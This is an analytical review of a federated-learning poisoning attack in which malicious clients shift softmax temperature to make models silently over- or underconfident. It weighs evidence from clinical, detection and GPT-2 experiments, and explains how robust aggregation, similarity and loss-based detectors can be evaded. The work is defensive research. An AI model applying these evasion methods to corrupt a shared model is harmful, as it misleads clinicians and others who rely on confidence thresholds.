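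The same research group had earlier recommended low training temperatures to honest clients. Lee, Kim and Ko (2024) reported in *Improving Local Training in Federated Learning via Temperature Scaling* that this technique, called logit chilling, made the global model converge up to six times faster on non-IID data and improved its accuracy. If every client trained this way and the global model then ran at a temperature of 1, the two-class model predicts that the clients would unintentionally cause more underconfidence than a minority of attackers could.

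### Attacker share, client differences and extreme temperatures

Lee and colleagues also varied the attacker share from 10% to 40%. Accuracy stayed nearly flat, while the shift in confidence grew with the share and reached 18 to 19 points in either direction at 40%. At 10%, the sECE already differed visibly from that of honest training, even though more than half of all rounds contain no attacker when five of the fifty clients are malicious and five clients are picked per round.

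The experiments did not test malicious shares below 10%. The two-class model suggests that the effect shrinks quickly as the share falls. If malicious clients hold 1% of the weight and use τ = 5, a true probability of 90% becomes 90.3% in that model. The shift measured on CIFAR-10 was larger than the model's, so the real effect at 1% might also be larger than 0.3 percentage points, but it would need to be many times larger to matter to most users.

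Attacked models also varied more from run to run than honest ones. On CIFAR-10, the spread in ECE across seeds was 0.59 points for honest training, 3.11 at τ = 5 and 4.27 at τ = 0.2. Random client selection is a likely reason, since the final model depends most on the last few rounds, and a run that happens to end with several honest rounds has some time to recover. Lee and colleagues kept their attackers active throughout, so they did not measure how fast confidence returns to normal after the malicious clients leave, which is important to an operator who discovers the attack.

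To test whether differences between clients' data would weaken the attack, the researchers varied α from 0.1, where each client holds mostly a few classes, to 10,000, where all clients have nearly the same mix. The most uneven data lowered accuracy and worsened calibration even without an attack. At every α, high temperatures still raised confidence relative to honest training and low ones lowered it, with similar accuracy across temperatures. Confidence also moved in the same directions when the researchers varied the ratio of learning rate to temperature between 0.01 and 0.1.

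In a sweep of temperatures from 1/50 to 50, accuracy began to fall at about τ = 10. The sweep used only CIFAR-10, so this threshold may differ on other tasks.

All these measurements describe average calibration on a common test set. Calibration may be worse than average for one hospital's patients, and *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) argues that averaging can hide miscalibration in particular domains even without an attack. Nobody has measured how the temperature attack's effect varies between clients.

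### Heartbeats and the threshold for review

The first of Lee and colleagues' three case studies is the most directly connected to a practical decision. They trained a small network to classify heartbeats from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, a public collection of heart recordings, and assumed that a clinician checks every prediction whose confidence is below a fixed threshold. They counted the correct predictions that the clinician would check needlessly and the wrong predictions that the clinician would not check because their confidence was above the threshold.

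At a threshold of 0.9, the honest model led to 1,647 needless checks and 250 missed checks, which are wrong predictions accepted without a check. An attack with τ = 0.2 raised needless checks to 8,465, about five times as many, and one with τ = 5 raised missed checks to 1,812, about seven times as many. The abstract describes the second result as a 7.2-fold increase in "missed critical cases", which overstates it because missed checks include harmless heartbeats that the model classified as abnormal. The experiment doesn't measure how many dangerous arrhythmias went unnoticed.

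Lee and colleagues also do not report the accuracy of the heartbeat models or the size of the test set. If the attack left the number of errors unchanged, the honest model must have made at least 1,812 errors, and the review must have caught at least 86% of them. The attack would then have disabled most or all of a safeguard that had worked well. If accuracy fell, some of the additional missed checks were new errors rather than old ones with higher confidence. A large fall is unlikely given the benchmark results, but those came from other data and other networks.

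The harm depends on the clinic keeping its threshold fixed. If the attack preserves the ranking of inputs in real networks, as it does in the two-class model, the clinic could avoid the harm by always reviewing the least confident tenth of its predictions. Lee and colleagues report no measure of ranking, so their results don't show whether this would work.

One of the two kinds of harm is also easier to notice. Clinicians who suddenly have to confirm several thousand more correct predictions will probably complain. Missed errors create no extra work, so the clinic may learn of them only when a patient's later history contradicts the model's prediction.

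Confidence thresholds are also used outside medicine. *GateDrain* (2026) studies EdgeBoost, a system in which a model on a device passes an input to the cloud if the gap between its two highest probabilities is too small. A temperature correction included with EdgeBoost's model reduces its ECE from 14.8 to 2.3 points. The uncorrected error is close to what the federated attack caused on CIFAR-10 at τ = 5, so an error of that size is large enough for developers to correct. *GateDrain* attacks this check during use and does not involve federated training, but an underconfident poisoned model would presumably also send more inputs to the cloud than necessary.

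### Object detection and text generation

For the driving case, Lee and colleagues took DETR, an object detector already trained on everyday photographs, and fine-tuned it on street scenes from the KITTI benchmark. DETR makes 100 guesses per image about where an object might be and gives each a probability that no object is there. The system keeps a guess only if this probability is below a threshold.

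At a threshold of 0.3, the detector kept far too many boxes after training with τ = 0.2 and almost none after training with τ = 5, which made it overconfident. Overconfidence can remove detections because most of the 100 guesses in a typical image correspond to no object. "No object" is therefore the model's most common answer, and overconfidence raises its probability, which can push real objects below the threshold.

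This is evidence that a shift in probabilities can disable a system that relies on a fixed threshold. It is much weaker evidence for a silent attack, because a detector that outputs almost no boxes has changed its answers, and anyone who tested it at the threshold used in the vehicle would notice. A developer might miss the problem by looking only at average precision, a common score for detectors that depends on the ranking of detections and not on their absolute probabilities. Lee and colleagues report the number of boxes, but that isn't enough to tell how many real objects the detector still found or whether the ranking was preserved.

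The text experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. A common method called top-p sampling then draws from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. An underconfident model spreads its probability more evenly, so this group grows and includes more unsuitable words. Lee and colleagues show how an unattacked model and one attacked with τ = 0.5 continue the same half-sentence about Abraham Lincoln, with one example from each. The unattacked model's text is coherent, while the attacked model's text soon becomes repetitive and ungrammatical and contains stray symbols.

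One pair of samples can't establish much, since sampling is random and even an unpoisoned model sometimes produces nonsense. Measuring how common such failures are would require scoring many continuations. The example also fits poorly with the idea of a hidden attack, because any reader would see that the text is broken. A large shift in confidence would change NLL and its exponential, perplexity, because both depend on the probabilities themselves, and language-model developers routinely monitor one or the other.

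The detector and GPT-2 were both trained with AdamW, and the argument for coupling the learning rate to τ does not hold for that optimizer. Some of the observed damage could therefore come from badly sized training steps rather than the shift in temperature. Comparing the attack with an honest client that used the wrong learning rate would separate the two effects.

### Size, baselines and the lack of replication

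The benchmark evidence for the basic effect is good. Confidence moved in the predicted direction on three datasets with three types of network, and the largest shifts were many times the variation between runs without an attack. The size of the effect in a working system is much less certain.

Lee and colleagues describe their benchmarks as cross-device, the category that includes phones, but fifty clients is more typical of a group of institutions. Institutions usually take part in most rounds, whereas here the server picked a tenth of the clients each round. The experiments therefore match neither setting closely. A direct test for hospitals would use perhaps ten clients, all present in every round and one of them malicious.

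The models were also small, and their accuracy on CIFAR-100 was low. If each of the five local steps used one batch of 64 images, as the stated settings suggest, the clients together processed about 160,000 images per run, roughly three passes through the 50,000 training images. Longer training would probably raise accuracy and leave less room for overconfidence, but it would also give the attackers more rounds to act, so the net effect is hard to predict.

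The heartbeat study lists ten clients in its main text and twenty in its appendix, with a quarter of them malicious in either case. The appendix may be right, since a quarter of ten is not a whole number. The average attacker share would be similar under both versions, and the discrepancy alone doesn't undermine the result, but it makes the study harder to reproduce exactly.

Released code would settle such details. Lee and colleagues promise to publish their code and mention an anonymised repository, but the preprint of 6 February 2026 contains no link to it. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public code, peer-reviewed version or independent replication, so all measurements of the temperature attack come from one research group. Later work addresses related problems. For example, *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026)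 considers malicious clients that send false scores during a separate calibration step after training.

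## Whether the server can recognise the malicious updates

A server that can see individual updates has a good chance of countering most kinds of poisoning. A client that tries to ruin a model or plant a backdoor usually sends an update unlike the honest ones, and the server can drop it or give it less weight. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, eight attacks that tamper with updates reduced accuracy under plain averaging to a mean of 62.4% on MNIST and 57.2% on CIFAR-10. The robust aggregation rule FLTrust raised these figures to 92.0% and 72.0%. Another rule, Multi-Krum, cut the success rate of seven attacks that try to make the model predict chosen wrong labels from 57.9% to 8.6% on CIFAR-10.

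None of those attacks targets confidence. Lee and colleagues tested the temperature attack against both rules and a third, FoolsGold.

### What the three rules compute

Multi-Krum favours updates that lie close to many others. The server assumes that at most f of the n updates in a round are malicious, then takes three steps:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, the sum of the distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
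3. It averages a chosen number of updates with the lowest scores and discards the rest.

Suppose five clients propose changes of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 6.0 to a single parameter, and the server assumes one attacker. Each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest updates, which gives 0.29, 0.13, 0.34, 0.89 and 36.25. If the server keeps the three updates with the lowest scores, it discards both the 6.0, which looks malicious, and the 2.0, which may come from an honest client with unusual data.

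FLTrust requires a small, clean dataset on the server. In every round, the server trains on this data itself to obtain a reference update g₀, and compares each client's update gᵢ with it by cosine similarity. This is 1 when two updates point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The cosine becomes the client's trust score Sᵢ, except that negative values count as zero. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own, so that no client gains influence by sending a very long one:

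combined update = (1 / Σᵢ Sᵢ) · Σᵢ Sᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ

FoolsGold is designed to counter sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many clients. The attacker's clients all send updates that serve the same goal, while updates from honest clients with non-IID data vary more in direction. The server sums each client's updates over the rounds and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of clients, using only the output-layer parameters that matter most for the predictions. It gives less weight to clients that closely resemble others, so an attacker loses influence by coordinating its clients closely. A correction step is meant to protect honest clients that happen to send similar updates.

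### FLTrust against the temperature attack

Lee and colleagues used the recommended settings for each rule and varied only the attackers' temperature. FLTrust preserved accuracy much better than the other two rules. It weakened the overconfidence attack compared with plain averaging but didn't stop it, and the model remained strongly underconfident when the attackers used temperatures below 1.

A trust score based on direction can do little against an attacker whose updates point in nearly the same direction as honest ones. Suppose honest updates have a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the server's reference update, malicious ones have 0.45, and a quarter of the clients are malicious. FLTrust then lowers the attackers' share of the total weight only from 25% to 23%.

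FLTrust may have worked better against overconfidence because it rescales updates. In the earlier two-class example, the malicious push on the logit was three times as strong at τ = 5 (0.30 upwards) as at τ = 0.2 (0.10 downwards). If real networks behave similarly, the overconfidence attack produces longer updates, and rescaling weakens it more. Lee and colleagues didn't compare update lengths, so this is only a guess.

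### Why accuracy collapsed under the other two rules

With Multi-Krum and FoolsGold, accuracy fell below about 50%. Confidence still shifted with the attackers' temperature, in the same direction as under plain averaging. Lee and colleagues conclude that the two rules discard too much information from honest clients and still fail to remove the attack.

The collapse was probably caused by the experimental setting rather than the temperature attack, which hardly changes accuracy under plain averaging. Multi-Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of attackers among the n clients in a round, so with five clients it covers only one attacker. When 13 of 50 clients are malicious and the server picks five at random, about 39% of rounds include at least two attackers. Discarding even one or two honest updates out of five also removes a lot of data, and with non-IID clients it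 may remove most examples of some class.

Results from Zhang and colleagues help to separate these causes. The table shows accuracy, in percent, averaged over the seven attacks aimed at chosen labels. These attacks often leave overall accuracy fairly high. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. The non-IID data came from a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5, which is more uneven than the α = 1.0 that Lee and colleagues normally used.

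| Task and data | Plain averaging | Multi-Krum | FLTrust | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 85.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 42.6 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 83.6 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 66.5 | 74.4 | 72.5 | Run failed |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 69.5 | 71.9 | 71.5 | Run failed |

FoolsGold did badly here even without a temperature attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to settings that don't carry over from one dataset to another. FoolsGold's collapse in the experiments by Lee and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about the attack.

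Multi-Krum, however, worked well in this benchmark despite the uneven data, so the small number of clients per round is a plausible reason for its collapse under the temperature attack. Short training may also have contributed, since Lee and colleagues ran 100 rounds in their main experiments and Zhang and colleagues ran 500. Zhang and colleagues warn that strict filtering slows training on non-IID data and may require a lower learning rate. Uneven data can still reduce accuracy substantially in other conditions. When clients made only one local pass per round, Multi-Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.7% with IID data to 52.0% with non-IID data, while plain averaging fell from 65.9% to 55.0%.

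A fair test of Multi-Krum would use 20 or more clients per round and include a run without attackers, to show how much the rule itself lowers accuracy. Until someone runs that test, the FLTrust result is the only informative one of the three, since few operators would deploy a model that had lost so much accuracy.

### How closely malicious updates resemble honest ones

Lee and colleagues also measured the resemblance directly. They trained the CIFAR-10 network for ten local steps at various temperatures and computed the cosine similarity between each resulting update and the honest one at τ = 1. For comparison, they also tested updates with random noise of three strengths added and updates trained on labels shifted by one to five classes. The temperature attack's similarity never fell below about 0.93, while the noisy and mislabelled updates typically scored about 0.2 or lower.

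Two further tests compared what the trained models compute. One takes the cosine similarity between the logits that two models produce for the same inputs. The other uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the models' internal features, here the values in the last layer before the logits. Suppose that X and Y hold these values for the two models, with one row per input and one column per feature, and that each column has had its mean subtracted. Then

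CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It measures whether two models treat the same inputs as similar or different, even if they store the features in a different arrangement.

To find the normal range of logit similarity and CKA between honest models, Lee and colleagues trained five with different random seeds. Any two usually scored above about 0.8 on both measures. Models trained at the attack temperatures fell within that range, with a logit similarity of at least 0.85 to the honest baseline and a CKA above about 0.8. Their accuracy was between 61.1% and 66.8%, compared with 64.4% for the baseline. Label flipping was easy to identify because the CKA stayed high while the logit similarity became very low. Strong noise lowered both measures and accuracy, while the weakest noise changed them little.

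These results show that the temperature attack is harder to detect than crude poisoning, but the measures are poorly suited to detecting a change in confidence. Neither cosine similarity nor CKA depends on scale. If an attacker doubled every logit, confidence would rise as it does at a temperature of 0.5, but the cosine similarity would still be 1. Doubling all the features wouldn't change CKA either. A model can therefore score perfectly on both measures and still be badly overconfident.

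The honest range is also wide, because separately trained models can differ much more than clients that start a round from the same global model and take five steps. A server that compared clients within a round might find a narrower honest range on IID data, though non-IID data would widen it.

A malicious update may be detectable even when its cosine similarity to the honest update is 0.93. That cosine corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees, so the component of the malicious update perpendicular to the honest one is 37% as long as the whole update. The attack's effect on the global model comes entirely from the difference between what malicious clients send and what they would have sent honestly. If this difference consistently makes logits larger, a detector that measures logit size could detect it.

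The server, however, can only compare clients that hold different data. Combining a client's updates over many rounds would average out the randomness of small batches and make a steady push on confidence easier to detect. But the effects of a client's unusual data are just as steady, so averaging doesn't remove them.

### Detectors based on confidence and loss

Some detectors use confidence or loss, which seem closer to what the attack changes. An early example comes from Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense*. Their premise is that any attack makes a client's model less certain. Each client computes a score from the loss ℓ on each of its training examples:

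score = exp(−W(½ · max(−2/e, (ℓ − log C) / λ)))

Here C is the number of classes, λ is a setting and W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w·exp(w). An example on which the model does no better than a uniform guess has a loss of log C and scores 1. Lower losses raise the score to at most 2.72, and very high losses bring it close to zero. Each client uploads its average score. The server rescales the averages to run from 0 to 1, divides the clients into a high and a low group with a standard clustering method, and excludes the low group. It gives more weight to the higher-scoring clients in the high group.

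Li and colleagues tested this with 50 clients, up to 75% of them malicious, against randomly reassigned labels and three attacks that disguise harmful updates as ordinary ones. With 75% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed between 56.5% and 57.8%, while plain averaging reached only 10.6% to 17.8% under the three disguised attacks. None of the tests involved calibration poisoning.

The overconfidence attack contradicts the premise because it makes models more certain. Its effect on the score would depend on how the client computes the loss. In the two-class example with z = 2 and a true probability of 90%, the average loss is 0.55 if the client uses its training temperature of 5, and 0.33 if it uses the ordinary temperature of 1. An attacker who uploaded a score based on the training loss might therefore end up in the low group. The attacker could avoid this by recomputing the loss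 at temperature 1, or by inventing a good score, since the server cannot check it. A false high score would also give the attacker extra weight.

The method also excludes at least one client in nearly every round, even without an attack, because rescaling always sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. With non-IID data, the excluded client may be an honest one whose cases are difficult.

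In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026) instead use changes in loss over time to detect malicious clients. Each client reports its average training loss, and the server computes the proportional change since the previous round. It flags a client whose loss jumps suddenly, or barely moves while still high. A flagged client keeps participating with reduced weight, and regains its full weight after a set number of rounds without another flag.

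The test was small, with five clients, one of them malicious, training on non-IID MNIST data for 20 rounds. Final accuracy was 84% with the detector and 41% with plain averaging. The only stated attack was that the malicious client reported false losses. Plain averaging doesn't use the reported losses, and Bhaskar and colleagues don't explain how false reports could have reduced its accuracy to 41%.

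They didn't test calibration poisoning either. A client that trained at τ = 5 from the first round probably wouldn't show a sudden jump in loss, and it could report any smooth curve instead of its real losses. The detector might catch an attacker who switched temperature abruptly halfway through training and reported the loss truthfully.

A server with trusted data can run each submitted model itself instead of relying on clients' reports. Several existing defences do this to measure accuracy, loss or prediction entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes. But *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds poisoned models that damage accuracy while keeping their prediction entropy within the range of honest clients' models.

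### Measuring the calibration of each submitted model

The most direct check would be to measure each submitted model's signed calibration error (sECE) on trusted data. An overconfidence attacker's model should have a lower sECE than the others, and an underconfidence attacker's model a higher one. No published experiment has tested this check against the temperature attack.

The server would need enough labelled examples that represent the data on which people will use the model. For a well-calibrated model with about 69% accuracy, the sECE has a standard error of up to about 5 percentage points when measured on 100 examples, and up to about 2 on 500. Testing every client's model on the same examples would cancel part of this error when the models are compared, because the easy and hard cases would be the same for all of them. Computation is a smaller obstacle, since the server only has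 to run each model, not train it.

It's unclear how large a difference the server would find between malicious and honest clients' models. The shift of nearly 12 points on CIFAR-10 built up over 100 rounds, and a single client takes only five steps in a round. Honest clients also start from the miscalibrated global model, so the models they submit are still partly miscalibrated.

The server would therefore learn more by measuring the change from the global model that the client received. In the two-class model, the honest and malicious pushes on the logit eventually cancel out. Each malicious push is then (1 − ρ)/ρ times as strong as an honest one, in the opposite direction. This ratio is 3 if attackers hold a quarter of the weight and 99 if they hold 1%, so a small group of attackers should be easier to single out, although it also does less harm. The server could look for this pattern without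 labels, using only mean confidence, but it would need labels to tell whether the honest clients were raising confidence or lowering it.

This clean pattern depends on all clients having the same kind of data. If an honest hospital sees mostly two of ten diseases, local training makes its model favour those two. On a balanced test set, the model may then confidently misdiagnose patients with other diseases as having one of the two. Its sECE would fall, much as it would under an overconfidence attack. Honest clients could also look like underconfidence attackers if they followed Lee, Kim and Ko's advice to train at low temperatures.

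Even a fairly accurate test would produce many false alarms. In the main experiments by Lee and colleagues, the server received 500 updates over 100 rounds, about 370 of them from honest clients. A threshold that flagged 5% of honest updates would cause about 18 false alarms per run. Repeatedly excluding the same unusual hospital would also make the model worse for that hospital's patients.

An attacker who knew about the check could measure its own model before submitting it and choose a milder temperature. The check would still limit the harm, because the attacker would have to keep every update within the honest range. This limit is less useful when honest clients vary more. The method looks most promising for a few institutions with similar data and a shared, labelled test set, and much weaker for phones whose users differ widely.

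### Secure aggregation hides what the server needs to inspect

Secure aggregation blocks all of these server-side checks in their usual form, including the calibration check, which needs each client's complete model.

Clients could still send a confidence score or a loss alongside their masked updates, but the attacker can falsify these numbers, and the server would have no model to check them against. Bhaskar and colleagues leave combining their method with secure aggregation to future work.

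They also describe two attempts to let the server check updates while keeping them private. PEAR computes similarities between encrypted updates. It might allow a rule like FLTrust to work without exposing the updates, but it would share that rule's weakness against attackers whose updates point in nearly the same direction as honest ones. FedGT uses group testing, in which the server checks groups of clients and works out from the results which members are malicious. Suppose a server arranges nine clients in a three-by-three grid and receives only the sum of the updates for each row and column. If one row and one column look suspicious, the client where they cross is the likely attacker.

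Group testing would dilute the temperature attack's signal, which is already weak. In a group of three with equal weights, a single attacker contributes only a third of the average, and the two honest clients pull confidence the other way. Smaller groups would make the attacker easier to detect but reveal more about each member's data. At the other extreme, under ordinary secure aggregation, the server can test the new global model's calibration but can't tell which client caused a shift.

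## Whether the server can monitor and repair the global model's confidence

Even when the server can't inspect individual updates, it can test each new global model for changes in confidence, which the attack must cause to do any harm. When Lee and colleagues plotted their CIFAR-10 results round by round, the accuracy curves for different attack temperatures almost coincided, but the curves for signed calibration error (sECE) moved apart. They conclude that an auditor would learn more from calibration than from accuracy, although they didn't test an alarm based on calibration.

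### How many labelled examples an alarm needs

An alarm has to distinguish an attack from chance variation in the test sample. For a calibrated model with accuracy q, the standard error of sECE (accuracy minus mean confidence) on n examples is at most

√(q(1 − q) / n)

The CIFAR-10 models were about 68% accurate. Compared with honest training, the attack lowered sECE by 12.6 points at τ = 5 and raised it by 8.6 points at τ = 0.2. The table gives both shifts in standard errors.

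| Labelled examples | Largest standard error (points) | Shift at τ = 5, in standard errors | Shift at τ = 0.2, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 12.1 | 8.2 |

The server could raise an alarm when sECE is more than three standard errors from its expected value, which happens by chance about once in 370 independent checks. With 500 examples, three standard errors is 6.3 points, so the alarm would almost always detect the average overconfidence attack and would detect the average underconfidence attack about six times in seven. With 50 examples, it is nearly 20 points, and the server would usually miss both. Milder attacks require far larger samples. The server would need about 20,000 examples for a one-point shift to equal three standard errors.

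Using the same examples in every round makes changes between rounds easier to see, but an unrepresentative sample then distorts every check in the same direction. The server must never train on these examples, since a model is usually overconfident about examples it has learned.

Getting 500 labels is harder for some tasks than others. A keyboard app can record the correct next word as soon as the user types it, but a cardiologist has to label each recording for a heartbeat classifier. An operator that uses FLTrust already has a source of trusted data and could take separate examples from it for this check. But if the test patients are easier to diagnose than the patients the model is used on, an overconfident model can look well calibrated.

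Only the accuracy term of sECE needs labels. The server can measure mean confidence precisely on thousands of unlabelled inputs, and a sudden rise of 12 points would be obvious. But confidence also rises in honest training as the model learns, so the server still needs labels to check whether accuracy has risen with it.

### What to compare the measurement with

Honest training can produce an sECE far from zero. In Lee and colleagues' benchmarks, the sECE of honestly trained models ranged from about +3 points on MNIST to almost −16 on CIFAR-100. A fixed limit of ten points in either direction would reject the honestly trained CIFAR-100 model and accept every attacked MNIST model.

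Uneven data can affect calibration about as much as the attack does. Peng and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on Dirichlet splits without an attacker and measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.6 points at α = 1.0 and 12.5 at the more uneven α = 0.1. The 12.5 is close to the 13.5 points measured under attack at τ = 5, although the two studies used different networks.

Peng and colleagues attribute the calibration error that occurs with honest clients to client drift, which makes the averaged model differ from one trained on pooled data. They also prove a lower bound on the calibration error that grows as the clients' label mixes become more different. The bound holds for at least one convex loss function, not for every model, and it shrinks over training rounds, so it doesn't show that honest federated models must remain miscalibrated. The measurements are stronger evidence of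 miscalibration than the bound.

To catch an attacker, the server needs a reference trajectory, meaning the sECE it would expect after each round of honest training on the same task. It could get one by simulating clients with trusted data or from an earlier run with vetted clients. A simulation may not reproduce the real differences between clients, and an earlier run is useless if the attacker took part in it. Attackers who start halfway through training are easier to detect, because the server can compare later rounds with the rounds before the attack.

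Deciding whether to release a model is simpler because the server does not need to know whether anyone attacked it. If a model is 13 points overconfident, a clinic that reviews predictions below a fixed confidence has the same problem whether malicious clients or uneven data caused the overconfidence. The server can compare sECE with zero to make this decision, and it can recalibrate the model in either case.

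### Errors that cancel

Lee and colleagues suggest that a future attack could target particular classes. If it made a model overconfident about one disease and equally underconfident about another, the overall sECE might not change.

Separate checks for each class would reveal this, but they need many more labels. If 500 examples cover ten classes equally, each class has 50, and the standard error per class is again up to 6.6 points. With 100 classes, each has five examples and a standard error of about 21 points. Running many tests also produces more false alarms. If the server tests all ten classes with a limit of two standard errors, an honest model will exceed at least one limit more than a third of the time.

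ECE counts every gap as positive, so gaps in different bins can't cancel, but chance variation pushes it upwards. Even a perfectly calibrated model with 68% accuracy can have an expected ECE of about five points when 500 test examples fall evenly into ten bins. An operator would do best to use sECE for the quick alarm and keep ECE and the class checks for larger samples, such as a test of the final model.

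### Measuring calibration on the clients' own data

If the server has no suitable labels, its clients may have them. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (Cormode and Markov, 2022) shows how to use these labels without collecting them. Each client runs the model on its own examples, sorts the scores into agreed buckets, and counts the positive and negative examples in each. Secure aggregation then gives the server only the total counts. If a bucket with scores around 0.85 holds 40 examples across all clients and 28 are positive, the true rate is 70%, so the model is overconfident there by about 15 points.

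The totals are the same however the examples are divided between clients, so non-IID data don't distort the result. Exact totals can still reveal information about individuals, for example to someone who knows the counts of all clients but one. Cormode and Markov therefore also consider differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that including or leaving out any one example barely changes the probability of any result. A number ε sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values mean more noise.

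The table gives their bounds on the error of a calibration curve built this way, leaving out constant factors. M is the number of clients, each with one labelled example.

| Protection | What the server receives | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Exact totals | 1/M^(1/3) |
| Distributed differential privacy | Totals to which the clients have jointly added a little noise | 1/M^(1/3) + 1/(ε·M^(2/3)) |
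| Local differential privacy | A separate, very noisy report from each client | 1/(ε^(1/2)·M^(1/4)) |

The first bound comes from balancing two errors. With B buckets, each holds about M/B examples, so chance variation within a bucket is about √(B/M). Treating all scores in a bucket alike adds an error of about 1/B. More buckets increase the first error and reduce the second, and the two are equal when B = M^(1/3). Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many clients, or 16 times as many under local differential privacy. Distributed noise hardly matters in large systems, because chance variation in the sample is already larger. In tests on three public datasets, Cormode and Markov found good accuracy under differential privacy with about 10,000 to 100,000 clients.

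An alarm based on sECE doesn't need a whole curve, only three numbers from each client: how many examples it tested, how many predictions were correct, and the sum of their confidences. Secure aggregation gives the server the exact totals, and dividing the last two by the first gives accuracy and mean confidence. Ten hospitals with 200 labelled cases each would provide 2,000 examples, enough to estimate an accuracy of 68% with a standard error of about one percentage point.

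Cormode and Markov cover only binary classifiers, but the top prediction of a model with many classes is also either correct or incorrect, so their method can measure the calibration of top predictions without modification. The method assumes that clients report their counts honestly, but an attacker inside the federation may not do so.

### Auditing a model whose owner may be dishonest

In *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is the model's owner. The paper's example is a lender that wants to reject a certain group without doing so openly. The lender makes its model uncertain about these applicants and sends them through a long review, giving low confidence as the reason. The predicted labels stay correct, so an accuracy test does not reveal the manipulation.

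Their attack, Mirage, uses the ordinary training loss for most inputs but trains the model to give nearly even probabilities for inputs in the targeted group. With C classes, the target probability is ε + (1 − ε)/C for the true class and (1 − ε)/C for every other class, where ε is a small number set by the attacker and is unrelated to privacy. With 20 classes and ε = 0.15, the true class gets 19% and each of the others gets 4%, so the correct answer still ranks first but with very low confidence.

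The audit uses a labelled reference set and a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It has three steps:

1. The owner commits to one model, which prevents it from substituting another later, and proves that this model produced the confidence for each reference example.
2. The owner sorts the examples into confidence bins and keeps running totals of confidence and correct answers, all in encrypted form.
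3. The owner proves whether the gap between accuracy and mean confidence is below a public limit in every bin.

The auditor learns only whether the model passed. False uncertainty can be part of the model itself, so proving that the committed model produced the outputs wouldn't rule it out. Rabanser and colleagues prove that an owner can give an ordinary network extra neurons that recognise a chosen range of inputs and change the scores only for those inputs.

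The table gives results for four of their five tasks, with accuracy in percent and calibration errors in points.

| Task | Targeted group and its share of the data | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Gap in the targeted bin | Proof time per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | Willow trees, 1.0% | 84.0, 83.9 | 6.6, 18.2 | 58.5 | Under 333 s |
| Age from face photographs | White men, 22.9% | 56.9, 57.0 | 6.7, 17.3 | 32.9 | 333 s |
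| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores who want a home improvement loan, 2.2% | 91.7, 91.8 | 0.9, 2.9 | 11.4 | 0.42 s |
| Income | Married people in professional jobs, 8.4% | 85.0, 84.9 | 1.1, 2.3 | 9.2 | 0.73 s |

On CIFAR-100, ECE rose by almost 12 points, although changing the confidence of 1% of the images can alter it by at most two. Unless the reported rise is wrong, the extra training also changed the model's confidence on many other images, which made the attack easier to detect than a precisely targeted one would be.

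Choosing the limit is difficult here as well. Rabanser and colleagues suggest tolerating an ECE of perhaps one to three points. At three points, both honest image models would fail, even though the owner had calibrated them, while both attacked models for loans and income would pass. The bin-by-bin test is better suited to small groups because it doesn't dilute their error across the whole dataset. Rabanser and colleagues advise auditors to treat a failure as a reason to investigate, since honest models can be miscalibrated too. The reference set must also include the targeted group, because the attack became much harder to detect as the researchers removed more of that group from the set.

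In federated learning, the server can run the global model on its reference data, so it needs no proof to check its own model. A proof would be useful if the member hospitals distrusted the server or wanted a regulator to check the model without seeing it. The temperature attack is easier to catch than Mirage in one respect, because it affects inputs in general, so any representative sample will show it. But a malicious client could train with the Mirage loss instead and lower confidence for one group of patients. Honest hospitals that treat such patients would pull the confidence back up. If few honest hospitals treated them, the overall sECE would barely change and only a check on that group would find the problem.

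Proofs might also let the server check some of what secure aggregation hides. Each client could commit to its local model, prove that the model is calibrated on a public reference set, and prove that its masked update came from the same model. Rabanser and colleagues' protocol doesn't include the last proof, and proving calibration would take too long for large networks. At 333 seconds per image, a proof over 500 images would take about 46 hours for each client in each round. Honest clients with unusual data might also fail the calibration check.

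### Repairing the finished model

Once the server knows that confidence is wrong, it can try to correct it with post-hoc calibration. Lee and colleagues tested four standard methods on attacked models, using 10, 50, 100, 250 or 500 labelled examples:

- Temperature scaling fits a single temperature, T, for all inputs.
- Platt scaling turns a score s into the probability σ(as + b) and fits the two numbers a and b.
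- Isotonic regression fits a step function that may never fall as the score rises.
- Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the measured accuracy of its bin.

Temperature scaling worked best but did not consistently restore calibration to the level of an unattacked model. The other three methods improved little with more examples, and in several cases they increased the sECE. Lee and colleagues conclude that post-hoc calibration is not a sufficient defence.

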